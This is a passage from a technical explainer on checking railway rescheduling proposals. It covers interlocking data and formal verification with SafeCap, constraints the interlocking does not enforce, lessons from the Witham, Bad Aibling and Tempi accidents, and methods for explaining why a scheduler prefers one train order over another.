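Suppose the real row for the branch route requires an overlap beyond platform 2, but the model omits this requirement. 1A leaves the platform at 10:05, and its last carriage is still in the overlap until 10:06. The model accepts 2B's route at 10:05, but the interlocking refuses it until 10:06. 2B clears at 10:12, and the total delay is ten minutes instead of nine. Sending 2B first would probably lose a minute in the same way, so the proposal may still be better. But in a plan with a dozen routes, a minute lost at the second route could disrupt the order of the remaining ten.

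A model can also be too strict. Taylor and colleagues found places where engineers had deliberately left out a standard rule. At one kind of platform, the interlocking allowed a "call-on" route, which lets a train enter an occupied platform, even though the first train had come in from the other end. A model built only from the standard rules would block that movement, so the replay could reject a workable plan to bring in a locomotive for the failed train.

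The mistakes a model can reveal depend on the source engineers build it from. A copy of the installed data gives the best prediction of what the interlocking will accept, but it reproduces any error in those data. If the data for the main line omitted the test for platform 1, both the replay and the interlocking would accept a route sending 1A towards the failed train. A model built from the control table would refuse the route. The railway could run both models and have engineers investigate any differences between their results.

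Models also go out of date, because a new platform, an added route or a changed speed limit can alter the rules. All three appear in a Network Rail standard on setting and locking routes. The replay program should record which version of the data it used and should not run if the installed version is different. Before anyone relies on the program, engineers could also feed it several weeks of recorded route requests and compare its answers with the real interlocking's.

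### Who checks the rules

A signaller cannot audit the control table or the interlocking's data during a shift. Iliasov and Taylor describe how both are prepared and checked beforehand in Britain. One person designs the control table and another checks it. A data designer then turns it into interlocking data, which go to a data checker, a tester and finally a "due diligence" checker. Any of them can send the work back.

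*Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) describes a shorter chain of checks in Belgium, where the expert who wrote the data also tests them and the engineer in charge of the project reviews them. This is weaker because someone who misread the control table while writing the data may misread it again while testing.

Testers cannot try every combination of values that an interlocking's data can describe, because there are around 2^2,000 of them. A small mistake can also have effects far from where it occurs. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a typing error in the name of a set of points needed for flank protection, which could make a different set move under a train.

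Newcastle University and the engineering company SYSTRA developed a program called SafeCap to prove rules about interlocking data instead of testing cases. An engineer first redraws the signalling plan in the tool, because most British plans exist only as images or CAD files. SafeCap then reads the interlocking data in their original format and translates them into a list of steps of the form "if these conditions hold, change these values". For one interlocking with 174 routes, the code for route requests alone became 7,774 steps.

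Signalling engineers write each safety rule in ordinary English, then in a restricted English that removes ambiguity, and someone translates the restricted version into logic. One rule requires the interlocking to confirm that no train is on a set of points before commanding them to move.

SafeCap proves the rules by induction. If a rule holds when the interlocking starts, and no single step can break it, then it always holds. In the invented station, two steps move crossover 101, one to reverse and one to normal. If both steps first test that the junction is clear, 101 can never move under a train, whatever trains have passed before. If the designer forgot the test in the step that returns 101 to normal, the proof for that step fails and SafeCap reports the failure. With about 50 rules and 10,000 steps, SafeCap must attempt roughly half a million small proofs.

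Induction can raise false alarms because the proof considers every state in which the rule holds, including states that the interlocking can never reach. Lloyd-Roberts, James and colleagues at Swansea University and Siemens Mobility say in *Improving Railway Safety* that such alarms often need lengthy inspection by experts. The usual remedy is to find a further fact that is true in every reachable state and add it to the proof. The team trained a program to explore an interlocking's states and chart patterns that might be such facts, then showed the charts to signalling engineers. A pattern that holds in every state visited so far still needs to be proved.

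British interlocking data are especially prone to false alarms because their designers once had to save processing power. To exclude an opposing route, the data generally test only its last part, since the other parts lock at the same moment and never release after it. A proof tool that lacks this fact would report the other tests as missing. SafeCap's developers added facts of this kind, and the tool now fails to prove fewer than one in 10,000 true statements.

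### What SafeCap has found

In trials on five real layouts, SafeCap found both real errors that engineers already knew about and all 12 that the team had planted. The team chose the planted errors to break rules that SafeCap tests, so the trials provide little evidence about how well it finds errors outside those rules. SYSTRA's *SafeCap* reports that the trials also found errors the team had not known about, in data that were not in service.

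*Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* reports that engineers had used the verification tool it describes on 26 British interlockings, 20 of them in live projects. The proofs took 3 seconds for an interlocking with 64 routes and 265 seconds for one with 190. SYSTRA estimates that the whole job takes a couple of days, including setting up the tool and writing a commentary on the results. Engineers can therefore run the check before the data go into service, but it takes too long for a signaller with trains waiting.

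The developers sort the findings into genuine errors, deliberate exceptions, false alarms and vulnerabilities, but do not say how many of each they found. A vulnerability is a place where the data are safe only because of something elsewhere, so a later change could make them unsafe. The routes set at a neighbour's request are an example.

According to Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2023), SafeCap has formal approval for use on the UK railway. Its developers have described it as advisory, adding to the manual checks without replacing any. Laibinis, Iliasov and Romanovsky (2025), in *Proof Semantics of Railway Interlocking*, have since formalised its reasoning in the proof assistant Coq, which reduces the risk that the method is unsound.

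A pass means only that the data obey the rules on SafeCap's list. According to *Configurable Interlocking Verification* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), the list covers part of what engineers must verify in a site's data, and those data are only part of the signalling system. The proof also assumes that the equipment on the ground matches the plan and that its wiring matches the data. In the Clapham crash of 1988, a wiring fault in an interlocking caused a train to run into the back of another at high speed, although the signaller had made no mistake.

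Nearly all of this evidence comes from SafeCap's own developers, but the wider record supports the general approach. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the operators RATP and SNCF and the suppliers Alstom and Siemens now routinely use model checking on interlockings. When Siemens first tried a similar tool on data containing three planted errors, the tool found those three and one that had not been planted.

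### What a counterexample looks like

When a proof fails, the engineer needs to know what could go wrong on the track. The raw output of a proof program is a list of often thousands, and sometimes millions, of true and false values. SafeCap's reports instead show the relevant parts of the signalling plan and the data side by side. Other tools give a trace, a sequence of states leading from start-up to the violation.

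*Why does it fail?* turns the list of values into a short tree of reasons. Its test case is a small interlocking from which the researcher deliberately removed the check that track 1 is clear. The proof program then found a state in which signal 21 showed "proceed" while a train stood on track 1.

Omitting "platform 1 clear" from the first row of the invented station's table would be the same mistake. The counterexample would have the main-line signal showing "proceed" towards the failed train, and the tree would have three branches:

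- The signal shows "proceed", because its green light is on.
- The route into platform 1 is unsafe, because platform 1 is occupied, because its track circuit reports a train.
- The route into platform 2 is unsafe, because crossover 101 is not reverse.

The first and third branches are true but expected. The second ends at a track circuit, so the engineer looks for that circuit in the data controlling the signal and finds it missing. The method cannot pick out the right branch by itself, because that requires knowing what the interlocking is for. Keeping the signal permanently at red would also remove the violation, but no train could then enter the station.

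## Checking what the interlocking does not enforce

A train can satisfy every entry in its row of the control table and still be unsuitable for the route, because the interlocking has no data on what powers the train, how long it is or who is driving it.

These are the main constraints to check separately. Railways keep their records in different ways, so the table gives the usual arrangement.

| Constraint | Usual record | Does a scheduler normally have the data? |
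|---|---|---|
| Overhead wire for electric trains | Track data and the operator's fleet records | Yes for the planned train, less reliably after a change of train or a power failure |
| Loading gauge, the size of vehicle that fits | Track data, vehicle data and special instructions for large loads | Yes for ordinary trains, less often for special loads |
| Axle load | Track data and, for freight, the list of wagons | Yes for the track, less often for the actual load |
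| Platform length | Station data and the train's formation | Yes for the platform, less often for today's formation |
| Engineering work | Published closures and the signaller's own log | Yes for planned work, less often for changes agreed by phone |
| Driver's knowledge of the route | The operator's training records | Rarely |
| Crew hours | The operator's crew roster | Rarely |
| Connections | The timetable and the control office's decisions | Yes for planned connections, rarely for how many passengers are changing |

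A missed connection is a cost, so it belongs in the objective. The other constraints can rule a route out altogether.

Track data may not be detailed enough for choosing a platform. The Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung's *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), a German accident report, lists the properties of a four-kilometre stretch of line in Bavaria, including its loading gauge, a limit of 22.5 tonnes per axle and an overhead supply of 15,000 volts. An entry like this shows that the line is electrified, but not that the track at every platform has an overhead wire.

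Crews and trains usually have separate planning systems. *Use case specification and requirement specification for disruption management* (Pietranera, Esposito and colleagues, 2024) sets out requirements for a European research project and treats crew, train and maintenance planning as separate functions. Links between these functions and traffic management had yet to be demonstrated. In one of its examples, a trip from B to C has no crew, but a crew member is already due to travel that way as a passenger. A scheduler without the roster could not determine whether such a crew member exists.

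Even a correct record can go out of date within minutes. At Paleofarsalo in Greece, on the afternoon of 28 February 2023, a train's defective current collector broke the overhead wire, which fell across the train and the track ahead. Trains in both directions shared the other track for almost nine hours, according to EODASAAM's *Head-on collision between a passenger train and a freight train in Tempi* (2025), the official Greek report on an accident later that day. A database listing the blocked track as electrified would have described the equipment correctly, but an electric train could not have run there.

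### If 1A is electric and platform 2 has no wire

Suppose express 1A is electric, but platform 2, which normally serves diesel trains from the branch, has no overhead wire. Every interlocking condition for 1A's route still holds at 10:02, so the signal clears. 1A rolls in, loses power and cannot leave.

The failed train still occupies platform 1, so both platforms are now blocked. If a diesel locomotive has pulled 1A clear by 10:45, 1A is 45 minutes late. 2B then enters and clears at 10:51, 44 minutes late. The total delay is 89 minutes instead of nine.

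The occupation table would not have revealed the problem, because it is based on 1A leaving at 10:05. Sending 2B first would not have solved it, since 1A would still go into platform 2 afterwards. Both plans the scheduler compared are impossible.

A workable plan sends 2B through at 10:01 and holds 1A outside the station until platform 1 is free. If the failed train moves away by 10:20, 1A clears at 10:23 and the total delay is 23 minutes. A scheduler with no data about the wire would reject this plan because it appears 14 minutes worse than the proposal.

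### Checked, assumed or unknown

A justification should mark each constraint to show what evidence supports it.

| Mark | Meaning | Example for 1A |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | A program compared a dated record for the train with one for the track, and shows both | 1A is electric and platform 2 has no wire, so the check fails |
| Assumed | The proposal relies on a value that nobody has confirmed today | 1A has its usual eight coaches, which fit the platform |
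| Unknown | The scheduler has no value | Whether 1A's driver knows the route through platform 2 |

One failed check is enough to reject the proposal. If no check fails but some constraints are assumed or unknown, the proposal is conditional, and the justification should name the person who can settle each condition. For 1A, the driver could confirm the number of coaches and their own knowledge of the route.

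How a program treats blank entries matters most. Suppose nobody has recorded whether platform 2 has a wire. A program that looks for a ban on electric trains finds none and accepts the route, while one that looks for a record of a wire marks the constraint as unknown.

The second program is safer, but if the data have gaps it will flag many sound plans, and signallers may stop reading its warnings. Railways should therefore record permanent facts, such as which tracks have wires and how long the platforms are, before they introduce the scheduler. Most of the remaining unknowns will then be facts that change from day to day.

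### Drivers as the last check

A driver sometimes notices a wrong route in time. At about 22:35 on the same day as the broken wire, a station master at Larissa in Greece, where station masters do the work of signallers, set two switches wrongly while bringing a local train into a dead-end platform track. The train's driver noticed the error, and EODASAAM found that correcting it took the station master's full attention for about six minutes.

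Half an hour later, passenger train IC-62 left Larissa over switches that led to the wrong track, and its drivers did not react. The investigators' main explanation is that running on the opposite track was not unusual. Other trains had done so on that section earlier in the day, and IC-62 had just done so on its way to Larissa. Drivers are most likely to question a route that looks odd, but in a disruption many correct routes look odd too, so drivers are a weak safeguard against a bad rerouting proposal.

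### ARS and a level crossing

Two systems can also produce a bad result together even when each follows sensible rules. *Fatal accident at Motts Lane level crossing, Witham, Essex* (2014), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes such a case. On 24 January 2013, a train going almost 100 miles an hour killed a cyclist at a bridleway crossing 700 metres beyond Witham station. The warning light was red, but the cyclist used the crossing regularly and may have become used to long waits before a train arrived.

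The interlocking had a rule to shorten these waits when a train stopped at Witham. If the route ahead was already set when the train reached the platform, the interlocking waited 75 seconds before turning the crossing lights red. Ten seconds later it cleared the platform signal.

The designer of the ARS software apparently did not know about this rule and added another, also meant to shorten the wait. ARS requested the route only after the train had reached the platform. By then the 75-second delay no longer applied, so the lights turned red at once, while passengers were still getting on and off.

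Some signallers made the waits even longer by using the "non-stopping" setting for every train. Drivers had asked for a clear run through the station, and signallers did not want to send trains towards a red signal without good reason. RAIB found no evidence that anyone had trained them to use the other setting.

| How the route was set for a stopping train | Time the lights were red before the train arrived |
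|---|---|
| As the interlocking's designers intended | About 44 seconds |
| By ARS | At least 90 seconds |
| With the "non-stopping" setting | At least three and a half minutes |

The train that hit the cyclist did not stop at Witham, and the lights had been red for only about 45 seconds, so the ARS rule did not lengthen that warning. The rule may still have contributed to the collision by getting regular users used to seeing a red light when no train was close. In two hours of observation at the crossing, investigators saw seven of 56 users cross against the red light, all during a single closure of 4 minutes 39 seconds.

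Network Rail (2016) later acknowledged that the automatic and manual controls "differed and conflicted". In a follow-up, Britain's rail regulator (ORR, 2017) recorded the conclusion that the different systems' designs had not been properly integrated.

A replay against the control table would have missed this fault because the interlocking was right to accept each route. A scheduler that chooses when to set routes adds another set of timing rules, so its checker should calculate how long each crossing will be closed before the train arrives. A possible limit is the British guidance for automatic half-barrier crossings, under which at least 95% of trains should arrive within 75 seconds of the start of the closing sequence, and half within 50 seconds. Engineers should also time some closures on site. RAIB found no evidence that Network Rail staff had done this at Motts Lane.

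### When a person's check replaces the interlocking's

In normal working, the interlocking keeps the signal at red if a signaller forgets about a conflicting train. But the signaller can authorise a driver to pass a red signal in degraded working, so the same lapse can put two trains on one track.

When a signal stays red, the signaller first has to decide whether the equipment has failed or is blocking the route for a good reason. RAIB's *Passenger train collision with a road vehicle at Redcar level crossing* (2025) describes a signaller who opened a crossing to let road traffic through and forgot that it was open. The interlocking correctly held the signal at red. The signaller authorised the train to pass it, and the train collided with a car on the crossing.

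On 23 February 2016, a substitute signal at Pinneberg in Germany permitted a regional express to enter an occupied section, according to EUB, then Germany's rail accident investigator. A substitute signal is an extra light that lets a train pass a red signal. The incident came two weeks after the much more serious accident at Bad Aibling.

In the Bad Aibling and Tempi collisions, neither of which involved an AI scheduler, a person authorised a train to pass a red signal without knowing a decisive fact that the equipment at the control panel could have shown.

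### Bad Aibling, 2016

On the morning of 9 February 2016, trains 79505 and 79506 collided head-on in the single-track section between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor. Eleven people died, and one of the injured died two months later. The trains were scheduled to pass each other at Kolbermoor, and one signaller controlled both stations from a panel at Bad Aibling.

By 06:39 the signaller had set the route for train 79506 to leave Kolbermoor, several minutes too early. When he tried to clear the signal for train 79505 to leave Bad Aibling, the interlocking prevented it because the opposing route was set. The Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung concluded that the equipment was working properly and that he mistook this for a fault. He lit the substitute signal at Bad Aibling at 06:43, and another further along the line at 06:45.

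The rules required the signaller to establish that the previous train had cleared the line and that no opposing train was entitled to use it. Instead, he checked whether the track sections were occupied. When he let train 79505 leave, the section ahead of it was empty because 79506 was still standing at Kolbermoor. He needed to know that 79506 already had a green signal to enter the same single track.

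The panel made this easy to miss. The lights for Kolbermoor were at the top right, while the signaller was working in the middle on the left. A lamp there showed that the signals on the line were locked, but not for which direction. A 1984 railway instruction called for direction controls with indicator lights on such lines, but existing installations had to be upgraded only as funds allowed. The investigators also found that the rule book lacked a first step for working out whether a refusal was a fault, and recommended adding one.

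The signaller realised his mistake before the collision. At 06:46:20 he made an emergency call, but he chose a group that included track workers and neighbouring signallers and left out the drivers. The trains collided 42 seconds later. The investigators calculated that a call to the drivers could have prevented the accident. The signaller had been playing an online game on his phone, and the investigators could not determine whether he would have forgotten the green signal without the game.

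### Tempi, 2023

At 23:05 on 28 February 2023, the station master at Larissa authorised IC-62 by radio to pass the station's northern exit signal. The signal was permanently red because renewal work was unfinished. The authorisation was for the track that northbound trains normally use.

The control panel could have automatically set every switch correctly for this route. The station master instead moved the switches one by one and left pair 118 as he had set it earlier for the local train. IC-62 crossed to the other track, where a freight train was coming towards it. The two trains collided shortly after 23:18, and 57 people died.

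No train protection system was in operation that could have stopped the trains. The drivers did not repeat the message back, and the station master did not ask them to. EODASAAM stresses that he was working alone, that he had limited experience of the panel, and that several pieces of equipment had failed.

Comparing the two trains' authorisations would not have revealed the danger, because on paper the trains were on separate tracks. The station masters at either end even exchanged departure times at 23:09, nine minutes before the collision. The check had to cover the actual position of switches 118, which the panel displayed. At Bad Aibling, by contrast, the track looked clear, and only comparing the trains' authorisations would have exposed the conflict. Anyone who authorises a train past a red signal therefore needs to check both the state of the track, including the switches, and the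 authorisations given to other trains.

### Should a scheduler make proposals during degraded working?

The main argument for using software to check what the interlocking does not enforce is that people have the least time to plan when equipment fails. At Larissa, the station master was dealing with a set of switches that a colleague had to move by hand, a level crossing stuck closed, complaints from residents and a report of a man on the tracks. Software could keep a list of every train's authorisation and show why the interlocking had refused a route. At Bad Aibling, a message that train 79506 had a green signal at Kolbermoor would have given the signaller the fact he lacked. A scheduler could also hold trains at earlier stations, so that fewer of them need permission to pass a red signal.

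The argument against this is that the scheduler may depend on the data that have failed. A failed track circuit gives it false information about where trains are, and it may never receive permission given by radio. At Larissa, a scheduler that assumed the switches matched the plan would have found no conflict. A timed proposal also draws attention to the delay from waiting when waiting may be the safest choice. System Bahn argues in an article about fallback working after Bad Aibling that safety must always come before smooth operation, and that if fallback procedures noticeably disrupt the service, the real problem is that equipment fails too often.

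The argument against relying on unconfirmed facts is stronger when a movement depends on a person's authority instead of the interlocking. The scheduler should treat the affected track as closed until someone has confirmed the facts on which the movement depends. Suppose the station in the example loses its indication of crossover 101's position, and staff need until 10:10 to inspect and secure it. 1A then clears at 10:13 and 2B at 10:19, a total delay of 25 minutes even if both trains run at normal speed. That is 16 minutes more than under the original proposal, but the original proposal relied on a crossover whose position is now unknown.

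Away from the affected track, the scheduler can go on making proposals as usual. At the junction itself, it should offer only reminders. Bickell reports similar advice from engineers at Lloyd's Register Rail, who recommend that new control centres start with simple process reminders and add fuller decision support once staff understand how the system behaves in service. For 1A, the reminders could be:

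- Find out why the signal is red.
- List every other train with permission to use the junction or platform 2.
- Confirm where crossover 101 lies, and record who confirmed it.
- Have the driver repeat the authorisation, including the track and platform.

The software can keep this list and record the answers, but the signaller should get the answers from the equipment, the staff on site and the driver, because the scheduler's plan shows only where the train is meant to go.

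## Answering why this plan and not another

A signaller who expects 2B to run on time into its usual platform may ask why the scheduler wants to send 1A first. This is a contrastive question, of the form "why this and not that?" In *Modeling and generating user-centered contrastive explanations for the workforce scheduling and routing*, Lerouge, Gicquel and colleagues (2024) call what the person sees in the plan the "fact" and what they expected instead the "foil".

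A good answer has to distinguish the chosen plan from the alternative. *Explainable Answer-set Programming* (2023) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's condition that the answer should contain a cause of the fact (here, the chosen plan) that is missing for the foil (the alternative). "Sending 1A first causes one minute less delay" explains why 1A should go before 2B. "Platform 2 is free" is true and helps 1A go first, but it doesn't explain the choice because it would help 2B just as much.

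### Forcing the alternative and solving again

The basic method is to add the signaller's alternative to the scheduler's model as a constraint, solve again and compare the two plans. For 1A and 2B, the constraint is that 2B uses the junction and platform 2 before 1A does.

| | 1A late | 2B late | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A first | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 2B first | 10 minutes | 0 minutes | 10 minutes |
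| Effect of sending 1A first | 5 minutes less | 4 minutes more | 1 minute less |

The last row is more useful than the totals because it shows who gains and who loses. *Explanations for combinatorial optimization problems* (Erwig and Kumar, 2024) illustrates this with an invented auction of four basketball teams. One buyer makes the highest bid, $800 million for Las Vegas, but is given another city. With Las Vegas, that buyer would pay $150 million more, but a second buyer would have to move to a city for which they bid $200 million less. The explanation can leave out whatever is the same in both solutions, so in a plan for thirty trains, the signaller would see only the few whose delay changes.

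*Guided Exploration of Iterative Schedule Modifications* (2026) describes a railway tool that makes a similar comparison when scheduling traction units, the vehicles that pull trains. For each possible change, the tool shows how it affects the delay of both units involved, and the net gain. If one unit gains ten minutes and the other loses ten, the net gain is zero, but an expert may still prefer the change because the first unit's delay matters more. Once the expert picks a change, the tool recomputes the schedule.

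The new plan may be worse than the first, equally good or impossible. It may also be better if the scheduler stopped before proving the first plan optimal. ADA-PMB accepts plans within 10% of the best possible, so a signaller's question could lead to a better plan. The software should then offer that plan instead of justifying the old one.

Forcing one change can also alter the plan in many other places, which makes the comparison hard to follow. Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, add a penalty for each difference from the original plan. This shortens the explanations, but it can make the alternative look worse than it is. If sending 2B first works well only when a third train changes platform, a heavy penalty would keep the third train on its original platform. A fair comparison uses the best plan that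 includes the signaller's alternative, even if the list of differences is longer.

Zehtabi and colleagues also assume that the alternative is possible, but a signaller's idea may not be. In their study of more than 240 people, participants were more satisfied with the original solution after seeing the explanations. None of the study's four problems involved trains, and greater satisfaction does not show that people could tell a good plan from a bad one.

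Answering each question requires another run of the solver. *Graph learning-assisted logic-based Benders decomposition for distributionally robust in-station train rescheduling* (2026) allowed five seconds per run in tests with up to 50 trains at a station, while ADA-PMB allows up to 60 seconds. A program could prepare answers to the most likely questions in advance. With ten trains at one junction, it could try swapping each pair of neighbouring trains in the order, which takes nine runs. That would take 45 seconds at five seconds per run, but nine minutes at 60 seconds per run unless several computers share the work.

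### What would overturn the answer

The comparison assumes that 1A reaches the junction at 10:02. Suppose it arrives *d* minutes later. If 1A goes first, both trains finish *d* minutes later, so the total delay is 9 + 2*d*. If 2B goes first, 1A has to wait until 10:07 anyway, so the total stays at 10 for any *d* up to 5. The two totals are equal when 9 + 2*d* = 10, which gives the 30-second limit (*d* = ½).

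Sending 1A first risks losing more time than it could save. If 1A arrives on time, sending it first saves one minute. If it arrives two minutes late, this order loses three minutes, because the total is then 13 minutes instead of 10. A signaller who thought these two outcomes equally likely would do better to send 2B first.

Other errors in the data have different thresholds.

| What changes | Total with 1A first | Total with 2B first | 2B should go first if |
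|---|---|---|---|
| 1A arrives *d* minutes later | 9 + 2*d* | 10 | *d* is more than ½ |
| 1A spends *e* minutes longer in the platform | 9 + 2*e* | 10 + *e* | *e* is more than 1 |
| 2B arrives *g* minutes earlier | 9 | 10 − *g* | *g* is more than 1 |
| 2B arrives *h* minutes later | 9 | 10 + 2*h* | Never |
| Each minute of 1A's delay counts as *w* minutes of 2B's | 5*w* + 4 | 10*w* | *w* is less than 0.8 |

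The first row holds for *d* up to 5, and the fourth gives the totals for *h* up to 4. The last row concerns the objective instead of the data. If 2B carries many more passengers than 1A, the railway may decide that a minute of delay to 1A matters less than 0.8 minutes of delay to 2B. That would reverse the recommendation even if the forecast stayed the same.

Errors can also combine. If 1A arrives 20 seconds late and then spends 30 seconds longer than planned in the platform, neither error reaches its own threshold, but sending 1A first now causes 10 minutes 40 seconds of delay, while sending 2B first causes 10 minutes 30 seconds.

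Solvers can report how sensitive a result is to small changes in the data, but the standard calculation does not work for problems with yes-or-no choices such as train order. *OptiChat* (2025) describes a program that answers questions about optimisation models. When a user asks for this calculation on such a problem, the program suggests trying a particular change and solving again. A scheduler could find the threshold for 1A in the same way.

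A justification should include the condition that would overturn the recommendation, in a form the signaller can check directly. "Send 1A first unless it will reach the junction after 10:02:30" gives the signaller a clock time to compare with the latest forecast, whereas "Sending 1A first saves one minute" doesn't show that the recommendation depends on the forecast.

This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would lead to a different plan. Zehtabi and colleagues prefer contrastive explanations partly because people often cannot make the change that a counterfactual describes. This matters less here, because the signaller only needs to find out whether 1A is late.

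### The chain of waits behind a delay

The signaller may also ask why 2B cannot clear before 10:11. In a disjunctive graph, where arrows fix the order of events, the answer is the longest path to the event "2B leaves". *LP Mining with LP2Graph* (Maurischat, Bešinović and Färber, 2026) describes train dispatching as a job-shop problem with blocking, in which a job keeps its machine until the next machine is free. Disjunctive graphs can represent both train dispatching and job-shop problems.

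With 1A first, two paths lead to "2B leaves":

- 1A can enter after two minutes, holds the track for three, and then 2B holds it for six, which makes 11 minutes.
- 2B can enter after one minute and holds the track for six, which makes seven minutes.

The first path is longer, so it determines when 2B clears. 2B clears at 10:11 because it waits for 1A, which cannot enter before 10:02 and needs three minutes. Waiting for 1A delays 2B by four minutes, the difference between the two paths.

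As long as every arrow on the longest path stays in place, 2B cannot clear any earlier, so a signaller who wants it to clear earlier can ignore every decision off that path. In a large plan, this may reduce dozens of train orders to two or three worth questioning. If two paths tie for longest, changing only one of them will not let 2B clear earlier.

The paths also explain the 30-second threshold. With 1A first, 1A's arrival time lies on the longest path for both trains, so each minute of lateness adds two minutes to the total. With 2B first, 1A's longest path runs through 2B and doesn't include 1A's own arrival time until 1A is more than five minutes late.

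A loop of positive length in the graph shows that an alternative is impossible. Suppose the signaller asks for 1A to go first and 2B to clear by 10:10. The deadline becomes an arrow from "2B leaves" back to the start, with a length of minus ten minutes. The path from the start to "2B leaves" takes 11 minutes, so the loop has a length of plus one minute. No set of times can satisfy it, because each event in the loop would have to happen a minute after itself. The loop's length is also the amount by which the request misses the deadline, in this case exactly one minute.

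Loops can also explain deadlock. In the single-track variant, 2B and 2C each wait for the other to move. If the model allows no time for clearing the track, this loop has zero length and the times appear to work, so a checker still has to replay the movements. A loop rules out the alternative only if all its arrows are fixed or come from the signaller's request. If the scheduler chose one of the arrows, reversing that choice may break the loop.

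### Finding the constraints that rule out an alternative

Some alternatives fail because of platform rules, routes or connections as well as waiting times. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2025) presents X-MILP, a general method that does not solve the original problem again. It adds the user's alternative as a constraint and requires the result to be at least as good as the original plan. If no plan satisfies all of this, a solver extracts a small set of constraints that cannot all hold together, though the rest can if any one is removed.

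For the question "Why not 2B first?", the set could be:

- 2B goes first.
- The total delay is at most nine minutes.
- 2B cannot enter before 10:01.
- 2B needs the track for six minutes.
- 1A needs the track for three minutes.
- 1A is due clear at 10:00.
- 2B cannot be less than zero minutes late.

The first, third and fourth constraints keep 1A out until 10:07. It then clears at 10:10, ten minutes late, which exceeds the nine-minute limit. If the set had not included the limit, the alternative would have been impossible rather than worse. If the solver had found no conflict, the alternative would have been as good as the proposal.

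X-MILP then draws the constraints as a graph, joins any two that share a variable, and labels each constraint with a prepared sentence. The researchers prove that the graph is always connected, so every reason links to the user's question, directly or through other reasons.

In tests on 1,440 project-scheduling problems with up to 90 activities each, the method took a median of 3.3 seconds to find the conflicting constraints, compared with 31.2 seconds to solve the problem. More than three-quarters of the explanations took less than a minute. Questions about why an activity could not finish earlier were among the slowest to answer, and signallers would ask those often. In one group of auction problems, an explanation took 550 seconds on average, about 20 times as long as solving the problem.

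The solver does not always find the smallest possible set of constraints. A program that does took about 40,000 times as long on average and found a set smaller by more than two constraints in only 7% of cases, so the faster method is the sensible choice. There may also be many valid sets, so another run could give different reasons for the same answer. In the example of 1A and 2B, "2B is due clear at 10:07" could replace the last item.

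Lera-Leri and colleagues leave out the size of the difference because research on explanation suggests that people prefer causes to numbers. A signaller needs both, because the same kind of list could rule out an alternative that is one minute worse or one that is forty minutes worse. A signaller with local knowledge might reasonably overrule the system and choose the alternative that is one minute worse.

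Another weakness of the list is that it omits 1A's forecast. The nine-minute limit depends on that forecast, but the list gives only the result. A signaller could confirm all seven items and still send 1A first when it was running a minute late. A railway using X-MILP should therefore show the threshold next to the reasons.

### Arguments, rules and prepared questions

*Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling* (Čyras, Letsios and colleagues, 2018) treats each possible decision as an argument. "This job goes on machine 1" attacks "this job goes on machine 2", because they cannot both be true. A schedule is feasible if its arguments do not attack one another and together attack every argument left out. A program can check this quickly and identify the attack that makes a schedule fail. People can also fix decisions, for example because a nurse is ill. The railway equivalent would be fixing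 decisions because platform 1 is closed.

The method can also show that moving any one job or swapping any two would not improve a schedule, but this is weaker than proving that the schedule is the best. Suppose six waiting trains share two platforms. One platform takes trains that need 7, 3 and 3 minutes, and the other takes trains that need 5, 3 and 3, so the platforms finish after 13 and 11 minutes. No single move or swap would get all six trains done in under 13 minutes. But exchanging both three-minute trains on the first platform for the five-minute train makes both platforms finish after 12.

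Čyras and colleagues study identical machines and jobs that can run in any order. Their model has no arrival times and measures only when the last job finishes, so it cannot explain why 1A should go before 2B. Lerouge and colleagues likewise conclude that the method applies only to a narrow class of problems.

The tool asplain works with answer set programming, in which people write facts and rules and a solver finds the combinations that satisfy them. Potassco's *Contrastive Explanation Graph* describes how asplain compares the actual situation with one in which the foil, the alternative the user asks about, is true. The tool may add or remove only facts and rules that someone has marked as changeable. In the toy example, James Bond would be poisoned if he were careless and touched a toxin.

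To answer "Why is 1A not using platform 1?", the tool could remove the failed train and find a plan in which 1A uses its normal platform. It also highlights the constraints that combining the two situations would break. Here, the failed train and 1A would together break the rule of one train per platform. This approach suits questions with a definite obstacle, but it is less helpful when both orders are possible and differ by a minute. The graph can become hard to read for larger problems, so the tool can remove parts that do not connect the question to a change.

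Lerouge and colleagues instead write templates for questions and answers in advance. Their users plan routes for mobile workers and ask, for instance, why Ellen does not do task 27 straight after task 17. The user picks a question template and fills in the names. The program turns the question into a small mathematical problem and puts the result into a prepared text, usually fast enough for interactive use. This approach could suit signallers well because they probably ask a limited range of questions, such as "Why does this train wait here?"

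In none of these publications did researchers test X-MILP, argumentation, asplain or the prepared questions on trains.

| Method | What the answer contains | Problems used as tests or examples |
|---|---|---|
| Solving again | The change in delay for each train | Four non-railway problems, and a similar display for traction units |
| X-MILP | Constraints that cannot all hold | Project scheduling and auctions |
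| Argumentation | The decisions that clash, or a better move or swap | Nurse rostering |
| asplain | The facts that would have to change | A toy example |
| Prepared questions | A text about the named task and worker | Routes for mobile workers |

Zieger and Richta expect people with better local knowledge to keep using the telephone to enquire about ADA-PMB's decisions. Some of those enquiries could become constraints. If a signaller knows that 2B would block a level crossing while it waits, the signaller could forbid the wait and have the scheduler solve again. The new plan would take the crossing into account, and the control office would have a record of why the plan changed.

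### What an optimality gap proves

An optimality gap limits how much better any other plan could be, but a gap for the whole plan does not establish which train should go first at one junction. To establish that, the solver needs a lower bound for the signaller's alternative.

Suppose a proposal for a large station causes 200 minutes of delay, and the signaller asks for a different order at one junction. After a minute, the solver has found a plan with that order that causes 206 minutes of delay and proved that no such plan can cause less than 188. The best plan with the signaller's order could therefore be up to 12 minutes better than the proposal or up to six minutes worse. To settle the comparison, the solver must either prove that every plan with that order causes more than 200 minutes of delay or find one that causes less.

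The solver can stop as soon as either happens. This may save much of the solving time, because the solver does not have to find the best version of the alternative.

Even a gap of zero does not measure how much lateness a plan can tolerate. Sending 1A first is provably the best plan for the forecast, but it becomes the wrong choice if 1A is 31 seconds late.

### Language models as translators

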